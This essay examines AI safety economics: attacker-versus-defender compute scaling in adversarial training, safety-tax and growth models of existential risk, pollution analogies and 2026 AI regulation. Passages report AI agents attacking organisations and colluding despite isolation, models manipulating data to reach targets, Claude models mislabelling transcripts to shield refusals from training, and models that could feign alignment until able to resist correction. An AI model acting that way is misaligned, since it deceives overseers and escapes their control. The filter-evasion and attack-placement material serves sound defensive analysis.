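Canale's 0.60 exponent applies to attackers whose computing power stays fixed. Howe and colleagues also measured what happens when it grows. They plotted the computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against the computing power used for defence, both on logarithmic scales. The slope was below 1 for every model size compared, so if the defender doubles its computing power, the attacker can keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own.

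If the slope were 0.5, a defender who used four times as much computing power would force the attacker to use only twice as much. If the attacker's computing power grew tenfold, the defender's would have to grow a hundredfold to hold off the attack. The effort needed to keep a model safe can therefore rise even if the model doesn't change.

Larger models shifted this balance towards the defender. They started from a better position on the plot, and Howe and colleagues think that attack could eventually take more effort than defence if the trend continues. That would require both larger models and continued adversarial training. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. The attack fooled the smallest Pythia film-review classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time, but one 50-fold increase in size made the spam classifier easier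 to fool.

Defenders also face attacks they haven't trained their models to resist. When the researchers moved the extra tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones lost much of it. When they moved the tokens to the beginning, training no longer protected any model reliably. The study tested only a few attacks and one kind of defence, mainly on classifiers. Companies also use separate monitoring models, which can take a different amount of effort.

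### When the required share can peak

This effort can also be expressed as a *safety tax*, the ratio of spending on safety to spending on capability. A *safety tax function* gives the tax needed at each level of capability to keep risk below a chosen limit.

Some problems have a lasting solution. Once engineers had error-correcting codes, they could send data reliably over noisy lines by adding a small amount of extra data. Other problems, such as computer security, need continuing work because new software brings new weaknesses. Many problems combine the two, requiring a lot of research at first and less ongoing work afterwards.

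Nobody has measured how the effort needed to keep AI safe changes as systems become more capable, but it should be low for systems too weak to do much harm. It may rise as systems become dangerous and researchers have to invent safeguards as well as apply them, then fall once they have solved the main problems. Whether developers can manage the effort depends mostly on how high it peaks, but a sudden peak is also hard to handle because some safety work can't start until the dangerous system exists.

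The share implied by a sum of fixed power laws can fall and then rise, as in the example of false answers and reward hacking, but it can't rise to a peak and then fall. A peak requires better methods, which lower *a* or *α*. Canale accepts that the exponents describe current methods, so a developer could improve a bad exponent by finding a better method.

Paying the tax slows capability research, though growth in resources limits the delay. A formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares when developers reach the same milestone with different shares of a growing research budget. It implies that cutting capability's share from *x*₀ to *x* delays any milestone by at most

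ln(*x*₀/*x*) / *G*

years, where *G* is the continuous growth rate of resources. If resources grow by 40% a year, moving 10% of the effort from capability to safety costs at most about four months, and moving half costs about two years. The formula assumes that research has no lags and that the shares stay constant.

### Why richer societies may buy more safety

Economists have similarly asked whether economic growth that creates a danger also makes people willing to pay to remove it. In *Are There Limits to Growth?*, Stokey (1998) built a theoretical model that produces an environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as income grows. Andreoni and Levinson (2001) attribute the curve's sharp peak to the model's assumption that only the dirtiest technology is usable below an income threshold. Pollution therefore rises in proportion to income up to the threshold, above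 which society can switch to cleaner technologies.

Whether pollution then falls depends on how quickly people lose interest in consuming more. If they lose interest quickly, they give up a growing share of their potential income for clean air. Stokey found that growth can continue only if increasingly strict pollution rules don't reduce the return on investment.

Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to human extinction and similarly permanent disasters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, developed it into a model in which the *hazard rate*, the chance of such a catastrophe per year, is

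*δ* = *kA*^*p* *x*^*q*

Here *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of potential output that society consumes, with the rest given up for safety, so consumption equals *Ax*. The constant *k* sets the overall level of danger. The model assumes that *p* is positive, so technology is dangerous if society does nothing about it, and that *q* is greater than both *p* and 1.

Suppose *p* is 1 and *q* is 2. If technology doubles and society consumes the same share, the hazard doubles. If society instead keeps consumption at its old level, the share halves and so does the hazard, since 2 × (½)² = ½. If *q* were smaller than *p*, society could lower the hazard only by becoming poorer.

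A second parameter, *γ*, describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. An extra dollar is worth *C*^(−*γ*) to someone consuming *C*. When *γ* is 1.5, doubling consumption makes an extra dollar worth only about 35% as much. Survival becomes more valuable as consumption grows, because people have a better life to lose. A society therefore accepts dangerous technology when it is poor and spends more on making it safe as it gets richer, so the hazard rises and then falls.

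### The condition for long-run survival

A falling hazard does not guarantee that civilisation has any chance of lasting. The probability of surviving for *T* years is

*S*(*T*) = e^(−cumulative hazard)

where the cumulative hazard is the sum of the yearly hazards up to year *T*. If the hazard starts at 1% a year and falls by 5% a year, its sum over all time is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so the chance of lasting indefinitely is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. If the hazard stays at 1%, the chance of surviving is 37% after 100 years, under 1% after 500 years, and zero in the long run. A hazard that falls only in proportion to 1/time also leaves no long-run chance, because its sum grows without limit.

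In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard falls fast enough only if *γ* is greater than 1. They set it to 1.5, a typical estimate from economics, with *p* = 1, *q* = 2 and technology growing by 2% a year. With these values, if today's hazard is about 0.1% a year, the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. The formulas imply that the hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year while consumption grows by 0.8%, so society in effect gives up 60% of its potential growth for safety.

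The model also implies that faster technological progress can improve the chance of survival. If each level of technology carries a certain yearly risk, moving through the dangerous levels faster means fewer years of exposure. With the same numbers, a ten-year jump forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

This conclusion holds only if every relevant technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety tools improve at their original pace and only dangerous technology accelerates, which can reduce the chance of survival to zero. The danger must also come from having a technology. If each new technology is instead dangerous to develop, like a trigger pull in Russian roulette, speeding up may leave total risk unchanged, and stopping would avoid the risk from developing later technologies.

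### Objections to the growth models

The planner in these models knows the hazard and can make the whole society pay for safety, but competing companies and countries may each hope that others will pay, much as countries do with cutting carbon dioxide emissions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) identifies lack of coordination as something that could keep the curve from turning down. It also uses hazard functions that rise with consumption and include no spending on safety, so growth steadily increases the danger.

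The effort required depends heavily on the shape of the hazard function. The original version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concluded that catastrophe becomes unavoidable if danger grows too fast with the size of the economy and safety research yields too little. By contrast, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), growth in a 2016 model by the economist Charles Jones competes with safety for researchers but isn't harmful in itself.

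The philosopher David Thorstad objects that writers mostly assert, without a strong defence, that humanity is passing through a temporary period of danger. He also criticised the model in an early draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, and they believe their revised model answers the criticism. The revised model does supply a mechanism by which the danger could pass, but nobody has observed an extinction hazard fall as societies grow richer, and the value of *γ* comes from studies of ordinary economic choices.

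### When a planner would stop using AI

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when a society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In a simple version of the problem, AI raises consumption at a rate *g* but carries a constant yearly risk *δ* of extinction. A planner chooses how many years to use it, then stops and keeps the gains. The planner should stop when

*u*(*C*) / (*C* × *u*′(*C*)) = *g*/*δ*

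The left side is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. It rises as people become richer, until another year of growth is no longer worth the risk. The table applies this rule with 10% growth and a year of life initially worth six years of consumption.

| *γ* | Yearly risk | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 140 | 50% |
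| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 11 | 5.3% |

The answer depends heavily on *γ*. When *γ* is 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. When *γ* is 2, the planner stops after less than five years, because more consumption adds little to a life that is already comfortable.

Halving the yearly risk increases the total risk in both cases, because a rational planner responds by using AI for longer. The calculation doesn't let the planner spend part of the gains on making AI safer, as society does to survive in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

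It also assumes that society is perfectly safe once it stops growing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) dispute this in a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, because a society that stops growing still has any risky technology it has already built. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

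## Whether the history of pollution and accidents applies to AI

Power stations, cars and airliners all became less harmful per unit of use while people used them more. An optimist about AI can turn that record into an argument by analogy:

1. Sulphur dioxide, exhaust pollution and deaths in air accidents fell while electricity generation, driving and flying grew.
2. They fell because people could measure the harm, engineers could remove it without giving up the product, and someone had a duty to remove it.
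3. AI harms meet the same three conditions.
4. So AI can become safer while it becomes more capable.

The record is accurate, but it includes only successes. Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions rose over the same decades. This fits the explanation, because carbon dioxide is easy to measure but expensive to capture, and few emitters have a duty to capture it. The explanation is incomplete, though, because cheap rail freight and cheap gas also reduced sulphur emissions by a large amount that no law had required.

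The conclusion also adds less than it seems to, because Anthropic's experiments on blackmail already showed that a developer can improve a model's conduct without making it less capable. The history is more useful for predicting whether a whole industry will keep making such improvements for years, which depends on how well AI meets the three conditions.

### Measuring harm that depends on context

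A kilogram of sulphur dioxide is the same quantity wherever it is measured, but the harm from a model's answer often depends on how somebody uses it. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a malicious website. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the recipient to click, as many honest emails do. Because the model never sees the website, a developer could stop it from writing phishing emails only by blocking all emails.

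Propaganda raises the same problem. A user can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Counting false outputs would miss most of that harm.

Safety engineers usually avoid this difficulty by judging a system in the setting where people use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety. For a self-driving car, the setting includes road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on the leading AI models typically concerns "upstream" safety, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application.

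Even a test of the right application can mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe a tool that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tests included information that would be missing when a warning was most useful.

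Car exhaust also varied with conditions, and European regulators responded by testing on the road. AI developers can likewise look for misconduct in real use, which is especially important because models can recognise tests. Narayanan and Kapoor think detecting misuse afterwards is far easier than building a model that prevents it, because an investigator can examine hundreds of queries from one account and sometimes the attack itself. But when they wrote in 2024, developers published too little to show how well such detection worked, and developers can't monitor copies that people run on their own computers.

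Investigators also have to trace a harm to its cause. After a plane crash, they know which aircraft to examine, but researchers still dispute how much harm social media does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. An agent that deletes a company's database may leave a log, but there may be no evidence when a chatbot's flattery leads thousands of people to make slightly worse decisions.

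### Removing harm without losing the product

A scrubber cleans a power plant's smoke after the boiler has burned the fuel. Similarly, a monitoring model blocks dangerous answers from another model without changing that model's abilities. But the limestone in a scrubber reacts with sulphur dioxide regardless of what the electricity is used for, whereas the monitor has to infer what the user intends.

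An AI filter also differs from a sulphur dioxide scrubber because people try to get around the filter. If a filter stops 95% of attempts, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 40% chance of getting at least one through, and someone who makes 50 has a 92% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and the developer may ban the account first, but a filter's success rate against casual users is a poor guide to its success rate against determined ones. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, formerly called AI Snake Oil, added that a filter has to be about as complex as the model it protects, because otherwise attackers can write messages that the model can interpret but the filter can't.

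O'Brien and colleagues left dangerous knowledge of biology out of their training text with little effect on other skills, much as a power station can buy low-sulphur coal. Hacking skill is harder to separate, like the carbon in coal, because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

A factory can clean its smoke at the chimney, but sycophancy and overstated results can appear in an answer on any subject, so a developer has to change the model itself. This doesn't have to take much training, since a small amount on ethical advice almost eliminated misconduct in Anthropic's experiment. But nobody can confirm that a bad behavior is gone from a model as directly as an inspector can confirm that a scrubber works by measuring the gas in the chimney.

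### Whether safety belongs to the model

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude in AI as Normal Technology that, with a few exceptions, safety is not a property of a model. To prevent misuse, they would rely mainly on defences where attackers use a model's output, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They would test models mainly to get early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They argue that outsiders should run those tests, because a developer that discovers an attack it can't prevent has to admit that it is releasing a dangerous product.

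Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. They make an exception for content such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between them. Readers of AI Snake Oil made the stronger objection that a model might do something malicious that no user requested. Every product built on such a model could inherit the tendency. One reader also accused the essay of confusing the claim that a model's properties can't guarantee safety with the claim that they can't create danger.

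Test results give each side some support. In the benchmark where agents had targets they could reach only by breaking a rule, Claude Opus 4.7 never broke one, while Grok 4.20 broke one in most runs. Both faced the same scenarios, so the difference came from the models. But models in that benchmark manipulated data far more often for a journal submission than for a grant renewal, so a model's record in one setting may not hold in another.

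Aviation regulators certify the design of an aircraft and also regulate pilots, airlines and maintenance. AI needs a similar combination, because an email scanner won't stop an agent from falsifying records and a well-behaved model can still write a phishing email.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge another drawback of defences outside the model, which is that the rest of society pays for them. Similarly, if a power station is allowed to emit sulphur dioxide, its neighbours have to buy air filters. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers should bear some of the cost, but that the law has no means of making them do so.

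### Who has to remove the harm

The Acid Rain Program capped total emissions, and plants without enough allowances paid an automatic penalty. By early December 2026, developers of the largest AI models had legal duties too, but none of the rules in the table limits how many incidents a model may cause.

| Rule | What it asks of developers | Start | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document models and summarise training content, with further duties for models that pose "systemic risk" | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
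| California's Senate Bill 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | January 2026 | A civil penalty |
| Illinois' AI Safety Measures Act | Make disclosures and protect whistleblowers, then adopt a safety framework and undergo yearly audits | January 2027, with the framework and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, an external audit and a board review | Target dates from 31 December 2026 | None |

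The EU has the strongest powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

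The EU has also delayed some of its rules. Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will now start in December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices in August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). One new rule, which took effect on 2 December 2026, is closer to an emission limit. It bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

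In the United States, the states have gone furthest in regulating frontier AI. The Governor of California (2025) announced that Senate Bill 53 would let companies and the public report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act, signed in July, as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that these two laws and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, have in effect set a national standard because developers operate in all three states.

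California has since passed two more laws. One creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reports. The other establishes independent organisations to assess models, but the scheme is voluntary, according to a press release from the California Senate.

The penalties are small relative to the turnover of the companies they apply to. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum would be $300 million (3%), and the largest Illinois penalty for a single violation would be $3 million (0.03%). Volkswagen paid $22 billion in the American diesel scandal.

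The White House accord has no legal force. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming* describes it as a voluntary pledge of self-regulation. It became more specific on 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board review by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

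Congress has stronger proposals before it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill introduced in November that would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency for a 30-day review before release. Anthropic's draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would let a federal judge halt a model only if it might soon cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the new Democratic majorities will probably press for safety legislation, but its scope and timing are uncertain because a Republican remains president.

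Defenders of the current AI laws can point out that pollution control also began weakly. The 1970 law exempted many old power stations, and regulators needed reliable monitoring before they could enforce a cap. Incident reports and audits could provide that monitoring for AI. For now, though, a developer could publish its framework, report every incident and pass its audit even if its incidents doubled that year.

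### More use and worse incidents

The identity for total harm from the first section shows how fast AI has to improve. If the number of tasks grows by a factor *a* each year and average severity by a factor *b*, total harm falls only if the incident rate drops by more than

1 − 1/(*ab*)

a year. In the table, the airline figures come from real passenger numbers, with severity per passenger held constant, and the AI figures are invented.

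| Case | Yearly growth in use | Yearly growth in severity | Yearly fall in incident rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines, 1970–2019 | 5.6% | none | 5.3% |
| AI, use doubles | 100% | none | 50% |
| AI, use doubles and incidents get worse | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| AI, use grows tenfold | 900% | none | 90% |

Airlines cut risk by about 7% a year, which was enough because flying grew slowly. AI use could grow much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Use could therefore grow many times over without any new users. If AI's share of work hours rose from 2% to 20%, incidents per hour of use would have to fall by 90% to keep the total from rising.

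Agents add to AI use in a way that a survey of working hours won't capture, because one person can start hundreds of them. They may also do more damage per incident as people give them more access and check their work less often.

The best developers have improved fast enough to offset a lot of growth. If real incidents fell as much as they did on Anthropic's destructive-action test, the 31-fold reduction would offset three years in which use doubled and incidents became 50% worse every year. But in the benchmark of rule-breaking agents, the average for nine model families hardly changed in a generation. With so little improvement, total harm would grow about as fast as use, even if incidents became no worse.

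### Three views of the balance

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks alignment is improving too slowly. He explained why in a March 2026 post on his blog, Windows on Theory, using graphs he called fake because they showed his intuitions rather than data. He believes models still fall far short of the reliability and security needed for high-stakes uses. He also wants alignment research, which has traditionally studied one model in one conversation, to cover systems with vast numbers of agents.

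Barak disagrees with people who hope that today's models are good enough to finish alignment research themselves. He expects the work to take many rounds of experiments, and companies to use AI for riskier tasks in the meantime. He considers governments' lack of preparation the worst news. He still opposes relying on a pause, which he thinks is impractical, and he isn't confident that governments would use the time well.

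The best news Barak reported was that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers could use them to monitor one another. Later evidence makes this less reassuring. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July worked together, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Lynch and colleagues then found that Claude models often mislabelled transcripts when correct labels would have helped train away ethical refusals. Both cases suggest that developers should test whether their monitors cover up for other models, though neither shows a monitor doing so in ordinary use.

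Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic, mainly because they expect important uses of AI to spread over decades. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to trust a system with serious decisions only after it has proved reliable in minor ones. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, by which they mean that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

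The incidents of 2026 do not fit this view well. Agents attacked real organisations during tests, before any customer had decided to trust them, so slow adoption would not have prevented the attacks. Still, the damage was limited. Baker Botts notes that the incidents leading developers disclosed had caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion.

Pessimists doubt that a falling incident rate means much. An advanced model might behave well only until it has enough power to resist correction, and safety training could make this harder to detect by teaching it to look aligned. CBS News reports that a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher warned in September that companies were building something that could threaten human existence by the end of the decade. No measurement supports that date, but incident counts can't refute the underlying worry, because a deceptive model would produce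 the same counts as a safe one until it gained that power. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, and that developers have an advantage because they can inspect a model's internal workings.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Sulphur dioxide leaves the air within days, so the air improves soon after a power station cuts its emissions. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash and had it repaired. Some AI harms could not be corrected in this way, such as the release of an engineered virus or the loss of control over a system that nobody can shut down.

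An average can hide these events. Suppose an AI system causes 1,000 small incidents a year at $1,000 each, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The small incidents cost $1 million a year, while the expected cost of the disaster is $100 million a year. A 31-fold reduction in the small incidents would lower total expected harm by less than 1%, even though the developer's incident reports would show a large improvement.

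The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly risk had been constant over the four years since ChatGPT made chatbots popular, the lack of a disaster would rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above 53% a year. The risk may also have grown with capability, which would make the early years even weaker evidence about the next one.

### Decades against months

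Regulators of pollution had decades to correct their mistakes. Congress wanted a limit on nitrogen oxides from cars by 1976. The limit became binding in the mid-1990s, and cars had changed little enough that it was still useful. Illinois' audits will begin about 18 months after the governor signed the law. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 4.3 months, it will grow about 18-fold in those 18 months.

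Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia objected to a federal proposal that would override state AI laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If task length kept doubling at the same rate, it would grow about 330-fold in three years, though the trend may not last that long.

Developers can also correct AI much faster than manufacturers can correct cars. A diesel car may stay on the road for 15 years, but a company can replace the model behind its chatbot for every user in a day. Replacing a model helps only with faults that someone has noticed and knows how to fix. It doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall old copies.
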